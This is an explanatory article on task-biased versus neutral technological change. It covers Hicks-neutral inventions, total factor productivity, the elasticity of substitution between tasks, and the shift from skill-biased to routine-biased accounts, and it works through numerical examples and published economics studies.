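# Task-biased technological change: how efficiency gains in particular tasks differ from economy-wide productivity gains

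## Tasks, technology and the idea of a neutral improvement

Task-biased technological change is technological change that alters the relative demand for tasks, the units of work that go into producing a good or service. It usually comes from a task-specific efficiency gain, in which a new tool or method makes some tasks quicker or cheaper and leaves the others unchanged. Economists contrast it with an economy-wide productivity gain, also called a neutral gain, which raises output from every task and every input by the same proportion. Both kinds of gain can raise total output, but they differ in how they affect the division of work between tasks, between the people who do them, and between people and machines.

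Two hypothetical offices each have one employee, who produces reports for clients and splits a 40-hour week equally among research, drafting, meetings and filing. In the first office, the employee becomes able to do 20 percent more of every activity in an hour. The office produces 20 percent more reports, and the employee has no reason to rearrange the week. In the second office, only drafting improves by 20 percent. The old amount of drafting now takes eight hours and twenty minutes, which frees an hour and forty minutes. If each report still needs the same amount of every activity, the employee can spread the freed time over all four and produce about 4.3 percent more reports, and drafting falls from 25 percent of the week to about 22 percent. But the office might instead write longer reports, or take on letters it used to turn away, and then drafting could take up more of the week than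 before.

Generative AI looks more like the second case. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found an average time saving of 1.9 percent across 156 work activities. The saving was 11.8 percent in problem-solving and data analysis, but ten activities took longer, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints.

### Tasks and who does them

Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Workers produce output only by applying their skills to tasks, and they can apply the same skills to different tasks at different times. An occupation is a bundle of tasks done by the same worker. *A Task-Based Theory of Occupations* derives these bundles from how tasks are assigned, so that an occupation consists of the tasks assigned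 to one type of worker. An occupation can therefore keep its name while its tasks change. In Autor's example of airport check-in counters, machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats, while computers also helped the agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets.

How finely to divide work into tasks is partly a matter of choice, and Autor warns that loose and inconsistent definitions of tasks have caused confusion. If "writing a report" counts as one task, the second office has had a modest improvement in its only task. If research, drafting, meetings and filing count separately, it has had a large improvement in one task and none in the other three.

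Tasks can be done by workers or by machines and software, which economists group together as capital. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give the example of a smartphone. The tasks include designing the phone, making the chip, battery, camera and screen, assembling the parts, checking the quality, managing the stock, and advertising, transporting and selling the finished product. Many of these tasks can be done in several ways. For example, craft workers, less skilled workers, people with computerised equipment, or robots could do the assembly.

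A firm that wants to keep its costs down compares the workers and machines that could do a task by cost per unit, which is their hourly cost divided by the units they complete in an hour. Suppose an assembly worker earns $30 an hour and assembles ten phones, at $3 each. A robot costs $50 an hour and assembles twenty, at $2.50 each. A design engineer could assemble fifteen but earns $90 an hour, which makes $6 each. The firm gives the task to the robot because it has the lowest cost per phone. The engineer is faster than the assembly worker but costs the most per phone, because an hour of engineering time has more valuable uses. The lowest of the three figures, $2.50, is the task price, which is the cost of getting one unit of the task done.

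The assignment therefore depends on wages as well as on what machines can do. If the assembly worker earned $6 an hour, assembly by hand would cost 60 cents a phone and the same robot would not be used. Autor reports that Nissan uses robots extensively in its Japanese car plants but far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level. The robots available to Nissan are probably much the same in both countries.

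In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a worker and a machine are perfect substitutes within any task that both can do, so the cheaper one does all of it. This is a simplification, since assembly workers use tools and robots need people to tend them. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that allowing for such help would not change their conclusions so long as it makes up a small share of the cost.

### Hicks's neutral invention and total factor productivity

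The standard definition of a neutral improvement predates the analysis of tasks and concerns labour and capital. In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) classified inventions by their initial effect on marginal products. An input's marginal product is the output that one more unit of it adds when all other inputs stay the same. A neutral invention raises the marginal products of labour and capital in the same proportion. A labour-saving invention raises capital's marginal product by a larger proportion than labour's, and a capital-saving invention does the reverse.

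Suppose that an extra hour of labour adds $30 of output and an extra hour of machine time adds $10. An invention that raises these to $33 and $11 is neutral, because an extra hour of labour still adds three times as much as an extra hour of machine time. One that raises them to $31.50 and $12 is labour-saving, even though it also makes labour more productive. Hicks stated that a labour-saving invention always reduces labour's share of total income, but reduces labour's absolute income only if it is very labour-saving. He also thought it unlikely that an invention would raise the marginal products of all inputs in the same ratio, so the neutral case serves mainly as a reference point.

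Economists usually write the neutral case as

Y = A × F(K, L),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and F describes how much a given combination of the two produces. A neutral invention raises A and leaves F alone. Whatever mix of workers and machines a firm uses, its output goes up by the same percentage, and neither input becomes a better buy relative to the other.

A Hicks-neutral improvement can still affect industries unevenly. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to many industries, they give each industry its own Hicks-neutral term. An invention can therefore be neutral between workers and machines in phone manufacturing and do nothing for hairdressing.

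The usual measure of the term A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) shows the calculation for American private business outside farming. In 2025, output grew by 2.6 percent and the combined input of labour and capital grew by 1.7 percent, so TFP grew by 0.8 percent after rounding. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.2 percent. Part of that growth came from more capital per hour and a change in the mix of workers, both of which TFP excludes.

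A TFP figure does not show whether an improvement was spread evenly across tasks. The second office gets 4.3 percent more reports from an unchanged 40 hours. An office in which every activity became 4.3 percent faster would record the same gain without needing to reallocate its hours. National data have the same problem. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, points out that the formula with a single A is valid if innovation improves the marginal productivity of all inputs equally, which he calls a strong assumption. Statisticians calculate TFP growth as the growth not explained by inputs, so it also includes measurement errors and the effects of omitted variables. Moura (2020), in *Total factor productivity and the measurement of neutral technology*, adds that the published American series mix neutral technology with sector-specific technology, and should not be used to measure neutral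 technology when the technology for producing investment goods improves at a different rate.

### Even across tasks, or even between workers and machines

Calling a technology "general" or "neutral" can mean that it improves every task to the same degree, or that it improves workers and machines to the same degree. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why firms need to rethink the way they measure productivity* illustrates the second meaning with the question of whether new robots or a reorganised workflow mainly let each worker produce more, or also get more out of the equipment and materials. A technology can be neutral in one sense but not the other. Clearer assembly instructions might speed up a person and a robot equally, but only at assembly. A pair of glasses might help a short-sighted worker at every task and do nothing for the machines.

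Uniform improvement in software is the case most likely to mislead, because it can still move particular tasks from workers to software. A shop might have three tasks: checking stock, drafting letters and calming angry customers. A worker does any of them for $10 a unit. Software costs $6 a unit for stock, $11 for letters and $30 for angry customers, so it checks the stock and the worker does the rest. If the software becomes 20 percent more productive at all three tasks, its costs fall to $5, about $9.17 and $25. The worker then loses the letters, despite the even improvement, because the software's cost was closest to the worker's in that task.

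If the worker had also become 20 percent more productive at everything, at the same wage, the worker's cost would have fallen to about $8.33 a unit. The software would still have handled the stock, and the worker would still have handled the letters and the customers. This improvement is even in both senses. "Even" refers only to the initial effect, as in Hicks's definition. If higher output later pushed up the wage while the software cost the same as before, the letters could still pass to the software.

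Acemoglu and colleagues analyze how a uniform improvement in machines affects pay. It raises total output, which pushes up the wages of every group of workers. It also strengthens competition from machines in tasks where workers and machines have similar costs, which pushes wages down, most of all for the groups that machines can most easily replace. An improvement confined to tasks that machines already do raises output without adding to this competition, so in their model it raises every group's wage. The result assumes competitive markets and a ready supply of capital at constant cost. Under those assumptions, an improvement that is uneven across tasks can be better for workers than a uniform one. The effect depends on whether the improvement reaches the tasks where costs are similar and so leads to automation, the transfer of tasks from workers to machines.

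### Complements, substitutes and bias

When a task becomes cheaper, firms and customers may want more of it relative to other tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ, is the percentage rise in a task's relative quantity divided by the percentage fall in its relative price. If a task's relative price falls by 1 percent and its relative quantity rises by half a percent, σ is 0.5. If the quantity rises by 2 percent instead, σ is 2.

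Washing and ironing in a laundry are complements. A customer who brings in ten shirts wants them all washed and ironed, and would not have them washed twice if washing became cheaper. Answering customers by telephone and by email are substitutes, at least for simple enquiries. If email becomes cheaper to handle, the firm can steer people towards it and staff fewer telephones. Tasks are complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At σ = 1, the relative quantity of a task rises in proportion to the fall in its relative price, so relative spending on the two tasks stays the same.

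Complements in this sense need not come in fixed proportions. If washing becomes cheaper, a few people may send in towels, which are washed but not ironed. Fixed proportions are the extreme case, where σ is zero. Hicks, who defined the elasticity for inputs such as labour and capital, likewise gave it as zero when a unit of product always requires the same quantity of the input, and as infinity when one input can replace the others without difficulty. The measure also applies outside firms. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the effect of faster online chores on how people divide their browsing time depends on the elasticity between leisure and productive browsing.

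The elasticity between tasks is easy to confuse with the elasticity between the workers or machines that do them. Workers and robots may be perfect substitutes at assembling a phone even though assembly and design are strong complements. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the overall elasticity between two groups of workers equals σ, the elasticity between tasks, plus a second term that is larger the more closely the groups compete for the same tasks. They assume σ is below 1, but two groups with similar abilities can still be close substitutes across the economy.

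An efficiency gain is task-specific if it raises productivity in a particular task, which can be measured with a stopwatch, but a technological change is task-biased only if it shifts relative demand, which depends on how buyers respond. Faster drafting has two opposing effects on the time an office wants to spend on it. Each page takes less time, but the lower cost per page leads the office to want more pages. *Tasks, Technology, and Factor Prices in the Neoclassical Production Sector* (2020) similarly separates the demand for tasks from the demand for the inputs that perform them, and finds that improving one input has two effects of opposite sign. Which effect is larger depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is exactly 1, the effects cancel, and a task-specific gain does not change how the office divides its working week.

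A technology that improves one task can raise demand for another task by more. Acemoglu (2020), in *Economic Growth Lecture 11*, gives the parallel result that when two inputs are complements, making one more productive increases demand for the other more than for the improved one. In a laundry that combines washing and ironing in fixed proportions, a faster washing machine leaves clean shirts waiting to be ironed, and further washing capacity is worth nothing until the ironing catches up.

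Relative demand can also shift without any task-specific gain, as it did in the shop. The software improved by 20 percent at all three tasks, but the price of checking stock fell by a sixth and the price of drafting a letter fell by a twelfth. The price of calming an angry customer did not change, because the worker could still do it more cheaply than the software.

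## What an efficiency gain in one task does to demand for that task

In the office where only drafting improves, the employee spends less time on each page but may want to write more pages. To work out which effect is larger, economists usually assume a constant-elasticity production function. Suppose that an hour spent on task j completes A_j units of it, so that L_j hours complete A_j × L_j units. Total output is then

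Y = [ Σ θ_j^(1/σ) × (A_j × L_j)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Σ means a sum over all the tasks, and θ_j is the weight of task j in production. The weights sum to 1. The function keeps σ the same however much of each task the office does, which is a convenient simplification. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, use this function to combine the tasks in an occupation. Acemoglu and colleagues use a version with equal weights to combine all the tasks in an economy. The formula has no value at exactly σ = 1, where economists use its limit, known as the Cobb-Douglas function.

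### How labour divides between tasks

Suppose that the office has a fixed total number of hours and can move them freely between tasks. It gets the most output by moving hours to wherever they add more, until the last hour adds the same amount in every task. Differentiating the production function gives the amount that the last hour in task j adds:

Y^(1/σ) × θ_j^(1/σ) × A_j^((σ−1)/σ) × L_j^(−1/σ).

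The first term is the same for every task, so it drops out of the comparison. Raising the rest to the power σ gives θ_j × A_j^(σ−1) / L_j, which must therefore also be equal across tasks. It follows that the hours in each task are proportional to θ_j × A_j^(σ−1), and that task j's share of all labour is

s_j = θ_j × A_j^(σ−1) / Σ θ_k × A_k^(σ−1),

where the sum in the denominator runs over every task k.

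The exponent σ − 1 combines the two effects of faster drafting. If drafting becomes 1 percent more efficient, its relative price falls by about 1 percent, and the office demands about σ percent more pages relative to the output of other tasks. Each page also takes about 1 percent less time. Hours spent drafting, relative to hours spent on other tasks, therefore change by about σ − 1 percent, falling if σ is below 1 and rising if it is above 1.

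To see what happens when several tasks improve at once, let a_j be the log efficiency gain in task j, which for small gains is nearly the same as the percentage gain. Let ā be the average of these gains over all tasks, with each task weighted by its share of labour. The numerator of s_j then grows by (σ−1) × a_j and the denominator by about (σ−1) × ā. The proportional change in the task's labour share is approximately

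(σ − 1) × (a_j − ā).

Labour moves only when the gains differ between tasks and σ differs from 1. No labour moves if every task improves equally, because a_j then equals ā everywhere, or if σ is 1, because the first bracket is then zero.

The second bracket also means that a task can improve and still gain or lose labour as if it had fallen behind. Suppose that drafting becomes 30 percent more efficient and every other task becomes 10 percent more efficient. The other tasks have improved by less than the average, so if tasks are complements, they gain labour, just as they would if they had not improved at all.

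In the office, drafting initially takes ten hours of a 40-hour week and then becomes 20 percent more efficient. The exact formula gives a new drafting time of about nine hours and twenty minutes at σ = 0.5 and about eleven hours and twenty-six minutes at σ = 2. Total output rises by 4.5 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second. For a gain of this size, the elasticity has little effect on output, but it determines whether the employee spends more or less time drafting.

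Small differences in efficiency growth can substantially change how labour is divided between tasks if they last long enough. Suppose two tasks have equal labour shares, and efficiency grows by 3 percent a year in one and not at all in the other. At σ = 0.5, the improving task's share of labour falls from a half to a third in about 47 years. The same logic applies to industries. In *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, Ngai and Pissarides (2007) study sectors whose TFP grows at different rates. When the sectors' products are complements, labour in the production of consumption goods gradually moves to the sector with the slowest TFP growth.

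### Output, price and labour

"Demand for drafting" can mean the number of pages people want or the labour and money spent producing them. An efficiency gain in drafting can move the two in opposite directions.

The output of the improved task rises relative to that of other tasks unless σ is zero, in which case tasks are used in fixed proportions and relative output stays the same. If labour can move between two equally efficient tasks and one becomes twice as efficient, its relative output rises by a factor of 2^σ, which is about 1.4 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 2.

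When a task becomes more efficient, its relative price falls. Workers who can move freely earn the same wage in every task, so the price of a unit is the hourly wage divided by the number of units a worker completes in an hour. Doubling the efficiency of one task halves its price relative to the others, whatever the value of σ.

The labour devoted to the task can rise or fall, and spending on the task moves with it, because spending here equals the wage times the hours worked. When labour can move between tasks and is the only input, a task's share of spending therefore equals its share of labour. At σ = 0.5, an efficiency gain increases the number of pages produced but reduces the hours worked and the wages paid.

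In a two-task example, the tasks have equal weights, each starts with half of the labour, and efficiency in one of them doubles. The table shows the size of the effects for three values of σ, first when workers can move between the tasks and then when they cannot. Wages are relative to a starting wage of 1.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers can move** | | | |
| Labour share of the improved task | 41% | 50% | 67% |
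| Output of the improved task | +66% | +100% | +167% |
| Output of the other task | +17% | 0% | −33% |
| Total output | +37% | +41% | +50% |
| **Workers stay in their task** | | | |
| Total output | +33% | +41% | +46% |
| Wage in the improved task | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Wage in the other task | 1.78 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

Doubling efficiency in both tasks would have raised total output by 100 percent in every column without moving any labour between them. A gain in only one task raises output by at most 50 percent for these values of σ. The rise is smallest when the tasks are complements, because the office cannot make much use of the improved task without more of the other, so it has to move workers into the task that has not improved. When the tasks are substitutes, the office can use more of the improved task instead, and it does a third less of the other.

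### When workers cannot change task

It is reasonable to assume that labor moves freely between tasks when one employee divides a week between drafting and meetings, but less reasonable when different people do the tasks. In the American survey data that Althoff and Reichardt use, about 90 percent of workers stay in the same detailed occupation from one year to the next. They estimate that workers find changing occupation as unpleasant as losing 29 percent of their wages.

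Suppose the two tasks in a laundry are washing and ironing, σ is 0.5, and workers cannot switch between the tasks. When washing becomes twice as efficient, the laundry washes twice as much, because the washers all stay in washing. Customers will buy that much more washing relative to ironing only if its price falls to a quarter of the price of ironing. Washers complete twice as many units at a quarter of the price, so they earn half as much as ironers. Their real wage, which is their pay relative to the price of the finished service, falls from 1 to 0.89. The ironers' real wage rises from 1 to 1.78, although their work has not changed.

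When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 2, the relative price of the improved task has to fall by only 29 percent for buyers to purchase twice as much of it. The workers who became more productive then earn 1.71 times their original wage, and the others earn 1.21 times theirs.

These wage gaps explain which way workers move when they can change jobs. At σ = 0.5, washers have a reason to retrain as ironers. If enough do, everybody earns 1.37 and washing employs 41 percent of workers. Ironers would be better off if the washers stayed in washing. At either value of σ, total output is only about 3 percent higher with free movement than without it. In this example, barriers between jobs affect who receives the gain much more than its size.

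Acemoglu and colleagues give the general result for workers who are fixed in their tasks. When a group becomes more efficient at its tasks by a small proportion a, the proportional change in its real wage is

(1/σ) × [growth of total output − (1 − σ) × a].

The first term is the productivity effect, which is the rise in labour demand that comes from higher total output. It reaches every group. The second is what the improved group loses, after allowing for the extra units it produces, because the price of its tasks has fallen. If labour is the only input, total output grows by s × a, where s is the group's share of total income. A group that earns a tenth of all income and becomes 1 percent more efficient raises total output by a tenth of a percent. Putting this into the formula gives

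(a/σ) × [s − (1 − σ)].

The improved group's real wage therefore falls if its share of income is below 1 − σ. This cannot happen if σ is 1 or more. At σ = 0.5, it happens to any group that earns less than half of all income. At the same σ, a 1 percent gain in efficiency would lower the real wage of the group with a tenth of income by about 0.8 percent and raise everyone else's by about 0.2 percent.

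The washers start with half of all income, which puts them on the boundary. A 10 percent efficiency gain would lower their wage by only about 0.2 percent. But every further gain reduces their share of income and takes them further below the boundary. By the time their efficiency has doubled, they earn a third of all income. A large gain can therefore hurt a group even when the first small part of it was harmless.

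If machines are another input, available at constant cost and used only in their own tasks, the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues give almost the same condition, except that s is the group's share of all wages. They conclude that a technology that "augments" workers may not raise their pay, especially if demand for their tasks is inelastic. The result is strongest when nobody can change task and no group can take over another's tasks, so it best describes the early effects on specialists, before people have had time to retrain.

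### The same condition inside a job

Althoff and Reichardt apply the condition to a single worker's time. In their model, each worker does several tasks, and the employer divides the worker's hours so as to get the most output. The share of time that goes to a task is proportional to

θ × γ^(σ−1) × f^(σ−1).

Here γ is how productive people are at the task with the technology available, and f is how well this worker's skills match what the task requires. The product of γ and f is the efficiency term A, so this is the same formula as before. It covers only the tasks that people still do, because in the model machines do all the work in any task that can be automated.

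In this formula, a better tool and a better-suited worker have the same effect on time. Workers spend more time on what they are good at if tasks are substitutes, but more on what they are bad at if tasks are complements, because the weaker task still has to be done and takes them longer. With complements, an employee who writes quickly but files slowly would spend much of the week filing. This result assumes that the employer decides how workers spend their time. Workers might prefer to do more of the tasks that teach them something, but the model rules out any agreement to let them.

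Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity for tasks within an occupation at 0.49, following an estimate by Humlum. For demand between occupations, they use 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates (1.34 and 1.81). With these values, the same invention could reduce the time each worker spends on a task and increase the number of workers in the occupation.

Suppose an economy has two occupations of equal size and workers can move between them. Drafting takes up half the working time in the first. If drafting becomes twice as efficient, its share of each worker's time there falls to about 41 percent. The occupation becomes about 37 percent more productive, and because the elasticity of substitution between occupations is 1.57, its share of employment rises from 50 percent to about 54.5 percent. Drafting falls from 25 percent of all hours in the economy to about 22.5 percent, even though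 more people work in the occupation that does it.

The elasticity between occupations is less certain than this example implies. *Biased Technological Change and Employment Reallocation* (Bárány and Siegel, 2020) reports that economists have not agreed on a value, though the earlier values it lists lie between 0.53 and 0.81. The paper uses 0.6, and with that value the first occupation's share of employment in the example would fall to about 47 percent.

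The estimates probably disagree partly because they measure different things. The figure of 0.6 describes how easily producers within one sector can replace one broad type of worker with another, while 1.57 describes demand across the whole economy, including the effect of customers switching to different products. When Althoff and Reichardt model industries separately, they use 0.90 for occupations within an industry and 2.98 for industries within a sector. Tasks and occupations that contribute to the same product therefore look like complements, while products can be substitutes. Whether faster drafting increases or reduces employment thus depends on whether customers can buy more of whatever the drafting goes into, as well as on how drafting fits with the other tasks in the office.

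### Common and task-specific parts

Any set of efficiency gains can be divided into the average gain, which is common to all tasks, and each task's difference from that average. These are ā and a_j − ā in the elasticity condition. The average gain raises output without moving labour between tasks, so all movement of labour comes from the differences.

In the two-task example, doubling the efficiency of one task is equivalent to making both tasks 41 percent more efficient, then making the first another 41 percent more efficient and the second 29 percent less efficient. The first step, common to both tasks, raises total output by 41 percent at any σ. The second, task-specific step lowers output by about 3 percent at σ = 0.5, for a total gain of 37 percent, and raises it by about 6 percent at σ = 2, for a total gain of 50 percent. It has no effect at σ = 1.

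Bárány and Siegel apply this kind of split to the United States between 1960 and 2017. They divide work into three sectors (low-skilled services, goods and high-skilled services) and three broad types of occupation (manual, routine and abstract). In their equation, a sector's demand for labour in one occupation relative to another depends on relative wages and on relative efficiency raised to the power σ − 1, as in the formula for movable labour. They then divide efficiency growth in each of the nine combinations of sector and occupation into a common part, a part for the sector, a part for the occupation and a remainder. The common part is an average weighted by labour income, so it corresponds closely to ā.

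Measured technological change was far from neutral. The common, sector and occupation parts together account for about 89 percent of the variation in efficiency growth across periods and combinations of sector and occupation, but the common part alone accounts for only about 6 percent. Adding the sector part to the common part hardly improves the fit, while adding the occupation part instead leaves only about 17 percent of the variation unexplained. With 12 industries and 10 occupations, the pattern is weaker, but the occupation part still matters more than the industry part. These figures measure how much efficiency growth differed, not the size of the average gain, so they would not show a large improvement that reached everyone equally in every period.

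The efficiency of routine work in goods production cannot be observed directly, so Bárány and Siegel infer it from wages, prices, income shares and output growth. They assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6. Under that assumption, if routine workers' share of pay in a sector falls by more than wage changes can explain, they infer that routine work became more efficient. With an elasticity above 1, the same data would imply that it became less efficient.

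The inferred figures also reflect other changes. Efficiency appears to have fallen in some combinations of occupation and sector, mainly those where employment was growing. Bárány and Siegel suggest that the tasks within these jobs may have become more time-consuming, that the occupation's importance in production may have changed, or that less capable workers may have entered, though they think the last is unlikely to explain much. Their evidence is therefore good evidence that labour demand shifted unevenly between occupations within sectors, but weaker evidence that particular tasks became faster, because an occupation contains many tasks and the data do not separate them.

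### Two ways an even gain can still shift tasks

The result that a uniform gain moves no labour depends on two assumptions that do not appear in the formula: people who become richer buy more of everything in the same proportions, and the cost of machines rises at the same rate as wages.

Demand for a good often does not rise in proportion to income. A household whose income doubles is unlikely to buy twice as much food, and it may more than double its spending on health care or travel. So even if every task becomes twice as efficient, demand shifts towards the tasks that produce what richer people want. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) estimate how spending responds to income and prices, using data on households in the United States and India and on 39 countries since the Second World War. They find that rising incomes account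 for most of the shift of activity between sectors within countries.

Bárány and Siegel simulate what would have happened in the United States if technology had improved only by the common part. Employment still moves from goods production to services, and the simulated changes in the sectors' shares of employment differ from the actual changes by about 25 percent on average. For occupations, the average difference is about 65 percent. Higher incomes can move workers from factories to hospitals, which employ more people in abstract occupations, but a neutral gain gives neither a direct reason to change its own mix of occupations. In the simulation, the routine share of employment within each sector even rises slightly, because wages in the other occupations go up.

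When they instead remove the effect of income on the mix of purchases and keep the uneven technology, the goods sector's share of employment falls by only 7.5 percentage points, compared with 24.8 in the data. Because they chose the strength of the income effect to make the full model match the sectors' shares of income in 1960 and 2017, the simulation is not independent evidence that the effect is large. The estimates by Comin and colleagues make a large effect more believable because they are based on individual households' spending.

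The second exception concerns whether workers or machines do each task. A gain that raises the productivity of workers and machines equally in every task moves no task between them at first, but it raises wages. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that firms make machines out of finished output at a constant cost, so machines do not become more expensive when wages rise.

Suppose that wages make up 60 percent of the cost of production and payments for machines the other 40 percent. A uniform gain of 1 percent makes every task that machines do 1 percent cheaper. With competition, the savings on all tasks end up in wages, which rise by 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.7 percent. Relative to the price of finished output, a unit of a worker's task now costs about 0.7 percent more. Machines' tasks have therefore become cheaper relative to workers' tasks, so firms use more of them. Firms also shift some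 tasks from people to machines where the two costs were already close.

In the shop where the worker and the software both became 20 percent more productive, a wage rise of just over 10 percent would be enough to shift the letters from the worker to the software.

How much this matters depends on how easily firms can get more machines. Althoff and Reichardt take the supply of capital as given and let its price adjust. An even gain then makes firms compete for the same stock of machines, and the cost of using them rises in the same proportion as wages, so no tasks shift between workers and machines. Software is probably closer to the case where firms can easily get more capital, since a firm can get another copy without taking it from someone else, although the computers that run it can be scarce for a time.

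## From skill-biased to routine-biased technological change

Economists analyzed the uneven effects of technology by workers' education before they analyzed them by task. Skill-biased technological change raises the relative demand for more educated or skilled workers. It became the standard explanation for why American college graduates' pay rose relative to other workers' pay in the 1980s, even though the supply of graduates was still growing.

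### The college premium

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, used 25 years of survey data on about 1.4 million American workers. They simplified the labour force into two groups, college workers and high-school workers, and divided everyone else between them. A person with some college, for example, counted as 0.69 of a high-school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate, because that mix best matched how such people's wages moved. Their equation for relative wages is

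log(w_C / w_H) = (1/ε) × [D − log(C / H)].

The left side is the log of the college premium, which is the wage of college workers relative to high-school workers. C / H is the relative supply of college labour, and D is the relative demand for it. ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers. It would equal σ, the elasticity between tasks, only if each group did one fixed task. When ε is large, employers can easily replace one group with the other, so extra graduates reduce the premium only slightly.

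Nobody can observe D directly. Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew at a steady rate and estimated

log premium = −0.709 × log relative supply + 0.033 × years + constant.

The coefficient 0.709 is 1/ε, so ε is about 1.41. The other coefficient means that the premium would grow by 3.3 percent a year if relative supply stayed the same.

Relative supply grew by about 4.5 percent a year. On its own, this would have lowered the premium by 0.709 × 4.5, or 3.2 percent a year, which almost exactly offsets the growth in demand. If supply growth slowed to 3 percent, the premium would rise by about 1.2 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent over eight years. If supply growth sped up to 6 percent, the premium would fall by about 1 percent a year. The premium roughly followed this pattern, falling between 1971 and 1979, when the supply of graduates grew unusually fast, and rising before and after, when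 supply grew more slowly.

The relative supply of graduates roughly tripled between 1963 and 1987, which should have lowered their wage premium. The premium was nevertheless higher in 1987 than in 1963, so demand must have shifted strongly towards graduates. Katz and Murphy found that most of this shift took place within detailed industries and occupations, so the growth of graduate-intensive industries could not explain all of it. The effects of trade were also small compared with the growth in supply. They concluded that the shifts within sectors probably reflected skill-biased technology, but they inferred this from wages and employment without measuring any technology.

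The elasticity is uncertain. Katz and Murphy were sceptical of their own estimate because it comes from 25 yearly observations that are not independent of one another, and their equation fits poorly around 1980. The inferred history of demand also depends on ε. With an elasticity of 0.5, the data imply that demand for graduates grew fairly steadily, while with an elasticity of 4 they imply that its growth slowed in the 1970s and sped up greatly in the 1980s.

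### What two groups of workers cannot show

D is only a measure of relative demand. To connect it to technology, economists usually assume that it reflects how efficient each group is, A_C for college workers and A_H for high-school workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, write this version as

change in log(w_C / w_H) = −(1/ε) × change in log(C / H) + ((ε−1)/ε) × change in log(A_C / A_H).

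With ε at 1.41, (ε−1)/ε is about 0.29. For the premium to rise by 3.3 percent a year, college workers' efficiency would have to grow 11.3 percent a year faster than that of high-school workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that this would have raised TFP by at least 1.9 percent a year, even if high-school workers had not improved at all. American TFP grew by only 1.2 percent a year. The model can match the growth of both the premium and TFP only if high-school workers became less efficient, which economists call technological regress.

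The model has the same trouble with falling wages. When college workers become more efficient, total output rises, and so does demand for high-school workers. When high-school workers become more efficient, their wage also rises, because ε is above 1. A growing share of college graduates should raise it too, by making high-school workers scarcer. Yet in Katz and Murphy's own data, the real weekly wages of high-school graduates fell by about 4 percent between 1979 and 1987. For men with a high-school diploma and no more than five years of experience, they fell by about 18 percent. Weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage may explain part of the fall, but in the model technology can cause it only by making workers less efficient.

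The equation has also predicted poorly in later years. *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)* (Autor 2026) reproduces a forecast based on the 1963–1987 data. The college premium rose less than forecast.

A model with two groups of workers also cannot explain job polarization, in which the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations gain shares of employment at the expense of those in between. Economists began to describe this pattern in the 1990s. Katz and Murphy's method treats a worker with some college as a mixture of the two groups, so that worker's wage cannot fall relative to both. A shift in demand towards graduates also gives no reason for employment to grow in the lowest-paid jobs.

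### Tasks that follow rules

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that the term "skill-biased" labels the link between computers and educated workers without explaining it. Their explanation starts from the fact that computers at the time carried out stored instructions that specified what to do in every case. A computer could therefore take over a task only if somebody could write down its rules. They called tasks with such rules routine, whether manual, such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line, or cognitive, such as a bookkeeper's calculations.

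A task is routine in this sense if it follows explicit rules that can be written into a program, so a task can be easy for people without being routine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read scrawled handwriting, but people could not explain how they did either well enough for a programmer to write the rules. Computers also made some nonroutine work more valuable by providing cheap information. A lawyer can build a better case after a comprehensive search of the literature, and a manager can make better decisions with up-to-date market data. Routine-biased technological change lowers demand for labour in routine tasks, and it favours graduates to the extent that they are better at nonroutine ones.

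In the formal model, output is

Y = (L_R + K)^(1−β) × L_N^β,

where L_R is labour in routine tasks, K is computers, L_N is labour in nonroutine tasks and β is the nonroutine share of income. Computers and routine labour are simply added together because they are perfect substitutes. The elasticity between routine and nonroutine tasks, σ, is 1.

Suppose that β is a half and computers become 1 percent cheaper. The wage for routine work also falls by 1 percent, because routine workers compete directly with computers. Firms use 2 percent more routine input for each unit of nonroutine labour, which raises the nonroutine wage by 1 percent. Some workers then switch to nonroutine tasks, and computers replace them. The real wage for routine work has fallen, although no worker has become less efficient. Labour has also moved between tasks at σ = 1, which a gain in workers' own efficiency would not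 cause. These effects occur because the improvement is in machines that compete with workers for the task.

Autor and colleagues measured tasks using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US Department of Labor examiners observed workplaces and scored more than 12,000 detailed occupations. The researchers chose one score for each of five kinds of task and matched the scores to employment data. The changes below are in percentile points of the 1960 distribution. They reflect only shifts in employment between occupations, with the task content of each occupation held fixed.

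| Kind of task | Score used to measure it | Change, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Direction, control and planning | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | Fell in every decade |

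Both routine measures had risen in the 1960s. From the 1970s, industries that adopted computers faster also shifted further from routine to nonroutine cognitive tasks, but the same industries showed no significant difference in the 1960s. The shift occurred even among workers with the same level of education, most clearly among high-school graduates and people with some college, so it is unlikely to have come only from hiring more college graduates.

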